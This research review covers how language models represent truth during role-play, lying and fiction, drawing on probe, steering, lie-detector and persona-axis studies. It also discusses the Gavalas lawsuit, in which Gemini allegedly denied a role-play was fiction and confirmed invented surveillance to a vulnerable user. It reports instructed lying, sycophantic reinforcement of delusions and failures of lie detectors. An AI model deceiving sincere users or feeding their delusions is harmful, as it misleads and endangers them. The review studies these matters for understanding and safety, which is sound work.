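This contrast is the most relevant result for conversational mode. The stories and role-plays all contain many false or unfounded claims, and two of them are about a conscious language model. If processing false sentences, or sentences about conscious machines, were enough to flip the readings, the stories should have flipped them too. The difference must have come from how the claims were presented, which is also how explicit fiction differs from role-play.

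The pattern could also be explained by what the user probably wants. A child who asks whether unicorns are real after a bedtime story is usually asking about the world. In a role-play, the next question is normally part of the game, and an honest answer would end it. A model that tracked the mode perfectly could therefore answer factually after a story and in character during a role-play, and might produce the same readings as those in the study.

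But the margin itself does not measure the mode, as a comparison of the settings shows.

| What comes before the questions | Mode | Margin on the questions it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Factual | Positive |
| A science-fiction story, on request | Explicit fiction | Positive, little changed |
| Opposite day | Playful | Negative, with the first probe |
| The chakra conversation | Role-play | Negative |
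| An argument between two copies of a model | Role-play throughout | Swings between high and low |

The margin is positive both with no conversation and after a story, so anyone using it to detect fiction would miss the story, the clearest case. In the argument, the margin changes from one message to the next, although both speakers stay in the same role-play throughout. The score measures which answer currently looks factual, which may depend on the mode but also depends on the character and the subject.

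Framing was not the only difference between the stories and the role-plays. Each story came in a single reply, whereas the role-plays lasted several exchanges and had the model make claims in the first person, in answer to direct questions. Any of these differences could explain the stories' weaker effect. For instance, a model might stay consistent with what it has said about itself without representing whether anyone is pretending. The larger effect of the story about a model that shared its name would fit that explanation.

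A fairer comparison would keep the claims, the number of exchanges and the narrator the same. In one version, the user could ask for a story told in instalments by a conscious machine, and in the other, talk to that machine as if it were real. If the readings still differed, the framing would be the likely cause. To find out whether the model represents the framing itself, the researchers would then need to train a probe on the difference between the two versions and test it on other subjects, which would take more than two stories and a handful of conversations.

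### Smaller models and Qwen3

The effect was weaker in smaller models. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed flips similar to those in the 27-billion version, but the 4-billion version showed little change on topic questions. Larger models may adapt more to what they are told, or the smallest model may be worse at using a long conversation. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

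The researchers tested only one model from another family, Alibaba's Qwen3 14B. They reproduced the opposite-day flips for both factuality and ethics, though with more noise. They could not extend the test to realistic conversations because Qwen3 14B answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly with no prior conversation, which is about what guessing would give. A flip can be detected only if the answers are right to begin with. The results for realistic conversations therefore come entirely from Gemma 3.

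### Steering before and after a conversation

All the readings so far were taken after the answer, so they can't show whether the representation affects what the model says. The causal test therefore needed a new probe at the token just before the answer. This probe was trained to predict whether the answer to a general question was "yes" or "no", again with and without opposite day, and the model was then steered along the resulting direction.

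With no conversation, steering made the model more likely to answer "yes", as intended. After the chakra conversation, the same steering made it more likely to answer "no" to chakra questions. On the consciousness questions, steering shifted answers the same way with and without the conversation. A steering direction that works in one long conversation may therefore fail in another.

For the same reason, a display that relied on a fixed direction would need checking at several points in a conversation. The steering result does not show that the flipped readings in the main experiments cause the flipped answers, because the two directions come from different tokens. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge this and say they have not found the mechanism behind the flips. They also point out that asking a test question may itself change the role the model is playing.

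### Features over time

Sparse autoencoders face a related difficulty. In Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, a team that includes Viégas and Wattenberg examines what these methods assume about the order of a text. Training keeps the number of active features low by adding a penalty at each token, so the penalty for a passage is the sum of the penalties for its tokens. In Bayesian terms, this amounts to assuming that

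P(z₁, z₂, …, z_T) is proportional to P(z₁) × P(z₂) × … × P(z_T)

where z₁ is the list of feature strengths at the first token, and so on up to the last token, T. Probabilities multiply like this for independent events, such as tosses of a coin. The method therefore assumes that the features active at one token say nothing about those active at the next, and that an activation near the end of a text needs about as many features as one near the beginning.

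Real activations fit neither assumption. In two language models, Lubana and colleagues found that the number of dimensions needed to describe an activation grew steadily with its position in the text. The previous 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variation in an activation. They also show mathematically that a sparse autoencoder that can use too few features will describe neighbouring activations with different sets of features. So if a model had a single state for "we are telling a story", a sparse autoencoder might split it into several features that are active at different points in the story.

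Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into two parts:

activation = part predictable from earlier tokens + new part

One method splits each activation into a part that can be predicted from earlier tokens and a remainder. An attention mechanism computes the predictable part as a weighted mixture of earlier tokens, and a sparse autoencoder describes the remainder. Trained on a billion activations from Gemma-2-2B, the method reconstructed activations about as accurately as standard sparse autoencoders. On short stories, the predictable part grouped tokens from the same event, while the features of standard autoencoders mostly grouped tokens by word, for example putting the uses of "and" together.

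The researchers also applied the method to 1,000 chatbot conversations. On a two-dimensional map of the results, only the predictable part clearly separated the user's words from the assistant's. The predictable part also traced a smooth path through each conversation, scoring about 2 on a measure of how much a path twists, compared with 25 to 30 for standard features.

Conversational mode usually lasts for many tokens, so the predictable part is a natural place to look for it. Nobody seems to have looked there yet. The existing test is a weak guide to what they would find, because it used only the first 350 tokens of each conversation, which usually covered a single exchange. Chat models also receive explicit markers of who is speaking, which makes it easier to separate user from assistant than to separate a sincere speaker from one who is pretending. Lubana and colleagues leave most causal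 tests to future work, and their method still assumes that the new parts are independent of each other.

Lampinen and colleagues cite this work to support a stronger claim, that features may not keep the same meaning throughout a conversation, but the mathematics does not establish that. A feature for fairy tales could violate the independence assumption by being active for a thousand tokens in a row and still mean "fairy tale" the whole time. The flips show that one kind of supervised probe can change its meaning. To show the same for sparse autoencoder features, someone would have to follow a feature with a known interpretation through conversations like the one about chakras.

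### Later tests of truth probes

No full replication of the conversation experiments seems to have appeared, but later studies have tested parts of the argument. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tracked a probe's readings through factual conversations in which a user asks again, agrees with the answer or disputes it. He trained the probe on the model's first answers and then left it unchanged. If the probe measured truth, its readings should have stayed low when the model's answer stayed wrong. On Qwen2.5-7B, they rose for 79 of 80 questions that the model got wrong twice, and they also rose when the model switched to the correct answer. Tran concludes that on this model the probe tracks how firmly the model keeps to an answer. Results on Llama-3-8B gave some support, but on four other models the pattern did not hold for new questions.

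Tran's conversations contain no fiction or role-play, so they show only that the output of a probe trained at the start of a conversation can mean something different one message later. He also cites a study by Sarkar and colleagues in which two language models worked on a task together. An assertion by one model could change the other's representation of whether a statement was true.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) poses a more direct challenge. It tested truth and lie detectors on models, including the same Gemma 3 27B, playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a wizard from Harry Potter. Each probe's score is how often it ranked a true answer above a false one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 is a complete reversal.

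An existing probe, trained by contrasting instructions to be honest with instructions to be untruthful, scored 0.982 when the true answers came from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from the character. This comparison is confounded, because the instruction to play a character appears only with the false answers. When both answers followed that instruction, the score dropped to 0.201, a reversal much like those in the chakra conversation.

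They traced such failures partly to compliance, or whether an answer follows instructions. In one test, the model had to put the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The probe then compared "(13)", the correct answer in the wrong brackets, with "[11]", a wrong answer in the required format. On Gemma 3, a truth probe like those Marks and Tegmark trained scored 0.050, so it nearly always ranked the wrong answer in the right format higher.

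von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe that included questions where the instructions demanded the wrong answer. On Gemma 3 it scored 0.945 in the easier comparison and 0.900 when both answers followed the character's instruction. This suggests that a reading of fact can survive role-play if the training examples are well chosen. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, likewise found that prompting Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures changed its truth readings little.

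The refitted probe in the conversation experiments had similar training, with wrong answers demanded on opposite day, but it still flipped. One possible reason is that training on a single game was less effective than training on the more varied examples used by von Klinski and colleagues. Length may also matter, because their characters came from a short instruction and answered one question, whereas the chakra conversation built up a character over several exchanges. Their probe also did worst on a character from fiction, scoring only 0.693 for the wizard on Gemma 3 when both answers followed the same instruction. Testing their probe on the chakra conversation would show whether the flips come from the probe's training or from the conversation itself.

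## What a model represents as true while it plays a role

A model that plays Charles Darwin may state that a "luminiferous aether" carries light waves, which physicists believed in Darwin's day but later rejected. One possible explanation is that the model still represents what is true, separately from what the character says. Another is that the role changes what the model represents as true, so that no separate representation exists while the role lasts. The flipped readings in the conversation about chakras support the second explanation only if the probe was still measuring truth by the end of the conversation.

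The first explanation fits a 2023 argument by Murray Shanahan and two co-authors. As Sturgeon and colleagues summarise it, the argument is that role-play is a better way to understand a chatbot's behaviour than human mental states. This is a claim about how to describe behaviour, and it doesn't establish that the network keeps a separate record of what is true, but there are reasons to expect one. Novels often contain characters who are wrong about something the reader knows, and a model predicts such text best if it represents both the fact and the character's mistake. The model's weights also stay the same during a conversation, so whatever it learned about light in training remains available.

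A model can fail to use knowledge it has, and a long context can change its answers even when nobody assigns it a character. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models the same questions before and after a long task. In one task, a second model spent ten rounds trying to change the first model's position on moral dilemmas and risky requests. When the persuader relied on information, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 72.7% of cases. In another, models read political texts of up to 80,000 words, with no instruction to change their views. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers to political questions after this reading. Masking the sentences closest in topic to the questions had no consistent effect, so the shift seems to come from the text as a whole.

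The changes also affected what the models did. Geng and colleagues gave them tasks in which choosing a tool implied a view, much as choosing a vegan restaurant suggests support for veganism. After persuasion, GPT-5's choices changed in 43.3% of cases. This is good evidence that context alone can change a model's answers and actions, but weaker evidence about what the model represents as true, because the researchers did not examine activations and most of their questions had no settled factual answer.

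### Fifteen historical characters

Sturgeon and colleagues looked for the difference inside Llama 3.3 70B and repeated their main tests on the smaller Qwen 3 8B. Their main results cover ten historical figures, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five generic characters, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, they compared two sets of 120 false statements on similar topics. The character would have believed the first set and rejected the second. Darwin's first set, for example, included statements about the aether. If a role changes what the model treats as true, playing the character should make the model represent the first set as more true than the second.

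They put the model into character in four ways:

1. A prompt described the character's identity, period, style and knowledge.
2. Up to 32 questions and answers gave facts about the character's life without naming the character.
3. The researchers trained the model on 300 answers written in character.
4. In a longer procedure called Open Character Training, they trained the model to prefer answers that fit a written account of the character's worldview, then trained it on self-descriptions in the character's voice.

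When asked for its name, birthplace or occupation, Llama answered in character in 100% of cases after the prompt, 98.4% after training on the 300 answers, and only 50.4% with 32 biographical facts.

To measure belief, the researchers trained a truth probe on simple statements collected by Marks and Tegmark, then put its readings on a common scale:

scaled score = (reading − average for false statements) ÷ (average for true statements − average for false statements)

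A typical false statement scores 0 and a typical true one scores 1. The researchers also ran two behavioural tests. In the first, they wrote the false claim into the model's reply, then had the user say that many experts disagree and ask whether the model was sure. In the second, the user asked a further question whose answer depended on the claim. For comparison, they ran the same kinds of test on models that had become broadly malicious after training on bad medical advice.

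| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in scaled truth score | False claims defended | False claims used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

In the last row, the score covers statements that deny historical atrocities or praise those responsible, while the behavioural results cover a wide mix of falsehoods. The malicious models also defended harmless false claims at high rates, so this behaviour is not specific to malicious beliefs.

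The first row supports a separate record. After training on the 300 answers, the model sounded like Darwin but usually gave up Darwin's mistakes when challenged, often without leaving the character. It defended 64.9% of the true statements that its character would have accepted, so it was not simply giving in to pressure. The paper reports that prompts and biographical facts also left the truth representation almost unchanged.

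Open Character Training had a larger effect. The trained model defended most of the character's false beliefs, and in a separate test it denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. Training can therefore change what a model treats as true, even if a prompt for the same character does not.

Even the lighter methods had some effect. In the published breakdown, truth readings fell for every kind of statement, but fell least for false claims the character would have believed. With a prompt, this moved those claims and the other false statements 0.86 apart on the probe's unscaled readings, in the same direction for all 15 characters. But the result depends on the measurement. After training on the 300 answers, the difference was 0.93 with the original probe, but it disappeared when the researchers retrained the probe on the new model and used the scaled score.

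Familiarity may explain part of this trace. The statements a character would have believed were mostly real theories from the period, while the other set included invented claims. A historical role could make old theories seem more relevant without making the model treat them as true. In Llama, facts about the right character produced a difference of 0.88, facts about other characters' lives produced 0.67, and encyclopedia-style facts produced about 0.33, so most of the effect did not depend on who the character was. But in Qwen, only facts about the right character had a positive effect.

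Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a probe to tell the two sets of false statements apart. It was 95.2% accurate, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction. If the probe detects what people of the period believed, the model can represent a character's beliefs without marking them as true, as the first explanation requires. But the probe may only distinguish old theories from invented claims.

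Several details of the method limit the conclusions. The researchers usually put each statement in the user's message, so the probe read the model's response to a claim rather than a claim the model was making. They report similar results when the statements were in the model's own reply. They also found that a probe trained on plain text did no better than chance on chat-formatted text at layers 24 to 30, but worked well at layer 56. Some of the results come from layer 30, including the 0.12 for Open Character Training, which was 0.20 at layer 56. The tests were also short, so they don't show whether a role that builds up over many messages has a stronger effect.

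### Lying on instruction

A model can also make false statements because it is directly told to lie, without playing a historical character. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told models to be honest, told them to be deceptive and answer incorrectly, or gave them a neutral instruction, then asked them to label statements as true or false. They examined the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct just before the answer.

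Both models usually followed the instruction to lie about simple statements. Llama's accuracy dropped from 97.1% under the honest instruction to 10.3% under the deceptive one, and Gemma's from 97.9% to 15.9%. According to the paper, all the models it tested readily lied when instructed to, but its figures vary widely between models. Under the deceptive instruction, Mistral-7B still gave the correct answer for 92.2% of simple statements, and the smallest Gemma model was right about half the time, which could be guessing.

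Linear probes could predict the instructed answer under all three instructions, with the highest accuracy around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. Long and colleagues infer that the model preserves the facts and that later layers reverse the answer. The probe results alone can't establish this. If a probe for truth computes

p(statement is true) = sigmoid(w·x + b)

then a probe for the opposite answer needs only a change of sign:

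p(instructed answer is "true") = sigmoid(−w·x − b)

Both probes use the same boundary. When every instructed answer is the reverse of the truth, a probe can be highly accurate whether the activations contain the fact, the planned lie or both. A better test would train the probe under the honest instruction and check whether it still labels statements correctly under the deceptive one, as in the first opposite-day experiment.

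A two-dimensional map of Llama's activations gives some further evidence that a distinction between true and false persists. True and false statements about cities began to separate around layer 8 and stayed apart through layer 32 under all three instructions. For more varied claims from other sources, true and false statements overlapped under every instruction, including the honest one. The activations may still differ in ways the map doesn't show, because it includes only the two directions along which they vary most.

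The deceptive instruction had its clearest effect on sparse autoencoder features. Average feature activity was similar under the honest and neutral instructions, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 (1 means the same direction). Under the deceptive instruction, the averages differed sharply from both, especially in layers 10 to 16 of Llama. One of the features that changed most at layer 16 was active almost only under the honest instruction, while one at layer 32 was active mainly under the deceptive one.

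Long and colleagues describe this as a reorientation of the model's truth axis, but their averages combine true and false statements. A feature that responded to the request for a lie, or only to the word "dishonest" in the prompt, would produce the same shift without changing how the model represents any fact. The researchers also did not test whether changing these features changed the model's answers. The study is therefore better evidence that Llama represents the instruction to lie than that lying changes what Llama represents as true.

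### One false sentence in three settings

Role-play, lying and storytelling can all produce the sentence "There are unicorns in Sinai", but the model needs different information in each case.

| Setting | What the user writes | What the reply must fit | Does the model need the true answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying on instruction | Answer incorrectly: are there unicorns in Sinai? | The opposite of the truth | Yes |
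| Role-play | You are the traveller Felix Fabri. Are there unicorns in Sinai? | What Fabri claimed | No |
| Storytelling | Write a story about the unicorns of Sinai. | The story so far | No |

A model can't reliably reverse an answer it doesn't represent, so it should still represent the truth when told to lie. The same argument doesn't apply to role-play, because a model speaking as Fabri needs to know only what he said about the unicorn he claimed to have seen. Evidence that models represent the truth while lying on instruction is therefore only weak evidence that they keep a separate record of it during role-play.

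Storytelling is different again, because the model can write the sentence as the assistant without claiming it is true. In the long-conversation experiments, two science-fiction stories changed the factual readings much less than role-play did. None of these studies had the same model produce one false sentence in all three settings and then measured its activations at the same word each time, though this would be useful.

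### Lie detectors and role-play

A lie detector should flag an instructed lie but not a story. Role-play is harder to classify, because a character may sincerely believe something the model represents as false. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) included role-play among 12 settings designed to make models lie. In one example, a drug company spokesperson blames a recall on packaging when the real concern is contamination.

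The detectors were language models trained to answer questions such as "Did you lie?" about a conversation. The researchers first recorded what each model said when asked neutrally, then checked whether it contradicted those answers under pressure. With Gemma 3 models, training raised the detection score (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training. On other kinds, the score stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking the model without training it.

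Detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model playing a spokesperson may hold different beliefs while it plays the part, as Smith and colleagues had argued in 2025. In that case, some statements labelled as lies would not be lies, and the detector would be learning to recognise a change of context. The result would fit equally well if the model represented the fact and the character's denial separately, and the detector had learned only surface features of its training examples.

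The categories are also not cleanly separated, since even the factual lies include a case in which the model speaks as a family's representative. In a role-play, "Did you lie?" is ambiguous because "you" could mean the character or the model. In tests without this extra training, models detected lies better when asked about another AI in a transcript, perhaps because a model in a role avoids breaking character.

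According to Hopkins and colleagues, an earlier benchmark, *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025), found that lie detectors do not generalise from one type of lie to another. This finding agrees with Hopkins and colleagues' main result, but it does not show whether role-play changes what a model believes.

Any such test needs a model that actually believes the opposite of what it states. Cooney, Africa and Irving, in *Did you lie?*, argue that many models trained to lie for research don't meet this condition, so earlier successes and failures of detectors are hard to interpret. They trained 13 models whose written reasoning gave evidence of the hidden belief. They report that detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt caused the lie, but that every detector based on activations or output probabilities became much less accurate when training caused it. A detector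 validated on prompted characters may therefore fail on a model trained to stay in character.

### The assistant axis

The experiments so far mostly measure whether a statement is true. *The Assistant Axis* measures which character is speaking, by comparing the chatbot's usual assistant with other characters. The researchers gave Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B a list of 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost, and collected 1,200 answers for each role. They averaged the activations in each set of answers that was sufficiently in character, then did the same for the model's ordinary answers to the same questions. The axis is a difference between averages:

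assistant axis = average for the usual assistant − average for the fully adopted roles

A separate method, which looked for the direction along which the roles varied most, gave a similar result. The assistant lay near one end of that direction in all three models. Pretrained models already seem to contain much of the axis. When the researchers pushed two of them towards the assistant end, the models more often described themselves as having helpful jobs, such as therapist or consultant, and less often as having a religious or spiritual purpose.

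When told to be an economist, Qwen normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. When steered away from the assistant persona, it answered that it had been born in São Paulo. With stronger steering, the other two models often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

Steering towards the assistant made the models less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt assigned them a malicious character. The researchers also developed a gentler method, which acts only when an activation h falls below a chosen point on the axis:

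new h = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1 for this example, and τ is the lowest reading allowed. If τ is 2 and the reading h·v is 0.5, the formula adds 1.5v to h and raises the reading to 2. A reading of 3 stays the same. The method reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence.

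To see how position on the axis changes over time, the researchers had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed near the assistant end when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's next position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous position.

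Position on the axis is a poor sign of whether a conversation is factual, fictional or playful. Someone who describes a painful experience is usually sincere, but such conversations moved the models away from the assistant, so a position far from it doesn't imply fiction. A model can also play a role while staying near the assistant. With the minimum in place, Qwen was still willing to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, although it refused or redirected the harmful requests.

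In the same role-play, the reading also changed while the pretence continued. Without the minimum, it fell when the user asked for the broker's background, which required the model to invent a life story. It rose when the user asked how to research investments, and after several such requests it returned to the assistant's usual range. The reading on the axis seems to depend partly on whether a request is typical of an assistant's work.

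The axis could still help a mode detector by showing when a model is speaking in an unusual character. The researchers propose monitoring it during deployment to detect when a model drifts from its intended identity. They did not measure truth along the axis, so a low reading can't show whether the model still represents the same facts as true.

### A test that would decide

The two explanations predict different truth-probe readings for statements about which the character is wrong. The table shows these predictions for a model playing Darwin.

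| Statement | True? | Would Darwin accept it? | If the model keeps a separate record | If the role changes what it treats as true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species change through natural selection. | Yes | Yes | True | True |
| Light can travel without a medium. | Yes | No | True | False |
| An aether carries light waves. | No | Yes | False | True |
| Species never change. | No | No | False | False |

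Only the two middle rows distinguish between the explanations. The researcher should take the probe's reading while the model answers in character, and repeat the test after a short prompt and after a long conversation. The probe's training examples should include instructions to give wrong answers, so that the probe doesn't merely detect obedience. If it still labelled the middle rows correctly while the model gave Darwin's answers, that would be strong evidence that the model keeps a separate record of what is true.

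The opposite result would need a further check, because the truth direction might have moved. The researcher could train a new probe during the role-play on statements about some subjects and test it on statements about others. If the new probe succeeded, the model would still represent the truth, but along a different direction. If it failed on the middle rows at every layer and token, the second explanation would be more likely, although a linear probe could miss a representation with a more complex form.

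A correct answer after the role-play ends does not show that the model represented the truth during it. The model could have kept a record of the truth throughout, or it could have worked out the answer again from its weights once the user changed the context. A researcher could distinguish these by altering the model's internal representation of what is true during the role-play and checking whether the later answer changes.

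Sturgeon and colleagues have statements of all four kinds and have run part of this test. Prompts, biographical facts and training on in-character answers did not lower the readings significantly more for truths that the character's period rejected than for truths it accepted. Open Character Training did in Llama. These results favour a separate record in short role-plays, but nobody seems to have run the same comparison over a conversation as long as the one about chakras.

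## When the user and the model take a conversation differently

A user may take as fact something a chatbot wrote as fiction, or the reverse. Suppose a chatbot could answer the same message with either "A unicorn is waiting behind the school" or "Unicorns don't exist". The table shows how each reply fits what the user had in mind.

| | The chatbot invents | The chatbot reports |
|---|---|---|
| The user is pretending | Both take part in a game, as with a bedtime story | The chatbot interrupts a game with a correction |
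| The user is sincere | The user may believe something made up | Ordinary factual exchange |

The columns describe only the reply, because a model could write the same sentence whether or not it represents the exchange as fiction. An unwanted correction is usually only a nuisance, but a sincere user who is given made-up information can be seriously harmed, as a recent court case suggests.

### The Gavalas case

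In March 2026, Joel Gavalas sued Google and its parent company Alphabet over the death of his 36-year-old son Jonathan. He alleges that Google's chatbot Gemini drew his son into a delusion and then encouraged him to kill himself. In the TIME report *Our Bond Is the Only Thing That's Real*, Chow (2026) calls it the first public lawsuit of this kind over Gemini. According to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*, Google had not filed an answer by April 2026, so the complaint gives only one side's account. However, Joel Gavalas found chat logs on his son's computer that would fill about 2,000 printed pages, and the Wall Street Journal reviewed transcripts for a report that To Vima republished.

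Jonathan Gavalas began using Gemini in August 2025 for shopping, writing and travel plans, and also talked to it about his failing marriage. According to NDTV's summary of a later Wall Street Journal analysis of more than 4,700 messages, the conversations moved from everyday topics to science fiction and AI consciousness. In a role-play that followed, the chatbot cast him as a spy helping it find its way in the human world. He named it Xia and came to regard it as his wife. According to the complaint, he believed it was a captive, conscious superintelligence that he had to free. In late September he went, armed with knives, to a site near Miami airport to intercept a truck that was supposed to be carrying a robot body for Xia. No truck came, and he died a few days later.

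In August, Gavalas had asked Gemini whether their conversation was a "role playing experience so realistic it makes the player question if it's a game", according to the complaint as quoted in The Indian Express' *Gavalas vs Gemini*. The Miami Herald quotes Gemini's reply, which repeated the phrase "role playing experience" as a question and answered "No." Gemini allegedly added that his question was a "classic dissociation response". Yet a Google spokesperson told Chow that the conversations were part of a lengthy fantasy role-play. If that description is right, Gemini gave a false answer when a true one could have corrected the misunderstanding.

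The transcripts show that Gemini gave the opposite answer on several other occasions, reminding Gavalas that it was a large language model engaged in fictitious role-play. NDTV counts at least 12 attempts to intervene, as well as several referrals to crisis hotlines. The breaks in character distressed and panicked Gavalas, and he quickly steered the conversation back to the story. According to Angelo (2026), the complaint accuses Google of designing Gemini to "never break character". That allegation is hard to accept as it stands, because the logs contain repeated breaks, although they didn't last.

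The story also included real addresses, which Gemini gave Gavalas and which he could visit. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, argues that finding real buildings there strengthened Gavalas's belief in the story. An empty lot might have shown him that it was fiction. When Gavalas sent a photograph of a number plate, Gemini replied that it had checked the plate and that the car belonged to the agents who were following him. Like the earlier sketch in which the president misses a train, the exchange combined a real subject with invented events, so confirming that the subject was real could not show whether the story was true.

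### What the logs can and cannot show about the model

Nobody seems to have published measurements of Gemini's activations during these conversations, and at least three accounts of the model's internal state fit the text in the logs.

Gemini may have represented the exchange as fiction throughout. In that case, its "No" was a line of dialogue, since a character in a thriller would normally deny being in one. Talk of self-harm could still have prompted it to interrupt the story with a hotline number. This explanation fits Google's description of a fantasy role-play, but it also means that the model failed to detect that the user had stopped role-playing.

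Alternatively, the role may have changed what Gemini represented as true. The probe readings for questions about Xia could have flipped, as they did for questions about chakras in experiments by Lampinen and colleagues. But those experiments used Gemma 3, a different Google model, and there is disagreement about what their probe still measured by the end.

Gemini may also have had no lasting representation of the mode. Each reply could have depended mostly on the latest few messages, so that a frightened message produced a disclaimer and an affectionate one brought Xia back. This is somewhat plausible because research on the assistant axis found that the user's latest message had a strong influence.

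To choose between these accounts, a researcher would need to take a mode probe that had passed the tests described earlier and run it on the saved conversations. The reading at the August question would be especially informative, because a reading of "fiction" beside the word "No" would support the first account. Only Google can run this test at present, since it has not released Gemini's weights.

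Google did have a different kind of automatic signal. The complaint says Gavalas's messages about self-harm and violence set off 38 "sensitive query" flags, but that Google didn't restrict his account or intervene in response to any of them. If these flags respond to subject matter, as the name suggests, a novelist working on a violent thriller would set them off too. They would help Google decide which conversations to examine, but they couldn't show whether the user meant what he wrote.

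### Shared pretence and how a player loses track of it

People also pretend together, and they usually keep the pretence separate from the rest of life. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) describes how this works in Dungeons and Dragons. Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen, who snaps at anyone who speaks out of turn. Callum plays Cadenza the Bard, who is devoted to her and answers every question with a rambling treatise on the meaning of life. They share what psychologists call an imagined workspace, a set of make-believe facts that both players can use and add to.

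Each player keeps track of both characters and of the other player. Callum needs an idea of what the Queen wants in order to choose the Bard's next move, and he revises it when Roberta does something unexpected. He also knows that Roberta wants to keep the game going and have a good time, and that some of the Queen's sense of humour may really be Roberta's. The players can surprise each other within limits, which depend on how they understand the game and what they already know about the characters. If the Bard began to discuss the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, Roberta might briefly step out of character to talk about the rules with Callum.

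Shared pretence therefore depends on two layers of conversation, one between the characters and one between the players. A player loses track of the pretence when these layers merge. Keeling and Street use the example to ask whether a chatbot's character has a mind, but it also suggests several ways the layers could merge in a chat.

The limits of the game can shift gradually. Whatever the players add becomes part of what they know about the characters and makes the next addition seem less strange. A chatbot that has discussed machine consciousness can go on to describe its own, then its captivity, and then a plan of escape, without any single message marking the start of a new game. Keeling and Street make a related distinction between a character that drifts over a conversation and one that changes suddenly because of a prompt. A sudden change is easier for a user to notice.

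A question about the game can also look like part of it. If Roberta, who plays the Queen, asks "Is this all a dream?", Callum can probably tell from her face and voice whether she is still playing. In a text chat, the same question could come from a worried person or from a character in a story about doubt. People who role-play online often mark out-of-character messages with "OOC" to prevent this confusion. Gavalas's question had no such mark, although it mentioned both a player and a game. The question "Did you lie?" can be ambiguous in the same way when someone asks it of a model playing a role.

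The greatest difference from the board game may be that nobody plays the model's character the way Callum plays the Bard. Keeling and Street reject the idea that the language model is a mind acting out the character. One reason is that several copies or versions of a model may produce different replies in one conversation. They also cite evidence that, outside the chat format, a model with chat training behaves much like one without it and shows no coherent psychology. They think the character itself is plausibly a mind that exists in the conversation, not in the network. They base this on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's theory that something has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it is the most efficient way to predict what it does.

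If they are right, a chatbot's disclaimer carries less authority than Callum's remark about the rules, because it comes from a different character. Roberta hears Callum's remark from the same person who was playing, but when a message about being a language model replaces Xia, the user hears from the default assistant and has to decide whether to believe it or Xia. Someone who thinks that a company is holding Xia captive could even take the message for the company's censorship. It is not known whether Gavalas understood the interruptions this way.

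The philosopher Jonathan Birch holds that the lasting companion is an illusion, because separate processing events, possibly in different data centres, produce each step of the conversation and users project a single partner onto the results. Keeling and Street reply that this would make the character like Wilson, the volleyball with a painted face that the castaway Chuck befriends in the film *Cast Away*. Wilson never does anything that could prove Chuck wrong about him. A chatbot responds, so two users with the same expectation about a character could test that expectation and correct it in the same way.

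This dispute has limited bearing on the present question, because Keeling and Street leave open whether such characters are conscious, and a character with beliefs can still state falsehoods. Even on their view, Xia being real as a character would not be evidence that the federal agents or the robot in the truck existed. A chatbot's ability to answer back may make the pretence harder to leave, because it supplies new and consistent details that its user did not invent, whereas Chuck has to supply both sides of his conversations with Wilson.

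### Feedback between user and chatbot

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) explains how such a misunderstanding could grow. Folie à deux is a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. The paper proposes that a chatbot and a vulnerable user can do something similar.

Human raters tend to prefer replies that agree with them, so a chatbot trained on their ratings learns to agree with users, which researchers call sycophancy. It also adapts its style and character to what the user has revealed. The user looks for confirmation and assumes that a fluent, sympathetic partner understands. When the chatbot endorses a suspicion, the user takes this for an independent opinion and states the suspicion more firmly. The model then computes its next reply from text that includes this firmer statement.

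This agrees with the earlier account of prompts as evidence. If each message in character makes the next one more likely to be in character, a single disclaimer is only one piece of evidence against all the messages before it. This effect could help explain why the story resumed so easily in the Gavalas logs, although Gavalas also actively brought it back.

To test the idea, Dohnány and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini play both the user and the chatbot in 300 ten-turn conversations. The simulated user had not received an invitation to a team lunch and wondered whether colleagues were leaving him out on purpose. The researchers varied how paranoid the user was at the start and gave the chatbot one of six characters, ranging from one that encouraged paranoia to one that asked questions. Another copy of the model rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10.

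The researchers then estimated how well each party's paranoia predicted paranoia in the other's next message, after allowing for the pairing of characters, the position in the conversation and each party's own earlier paranoia. The coefficient was 0.374 from chatbot to user and 0.450 from user to chatbot, both clearly different from zero.

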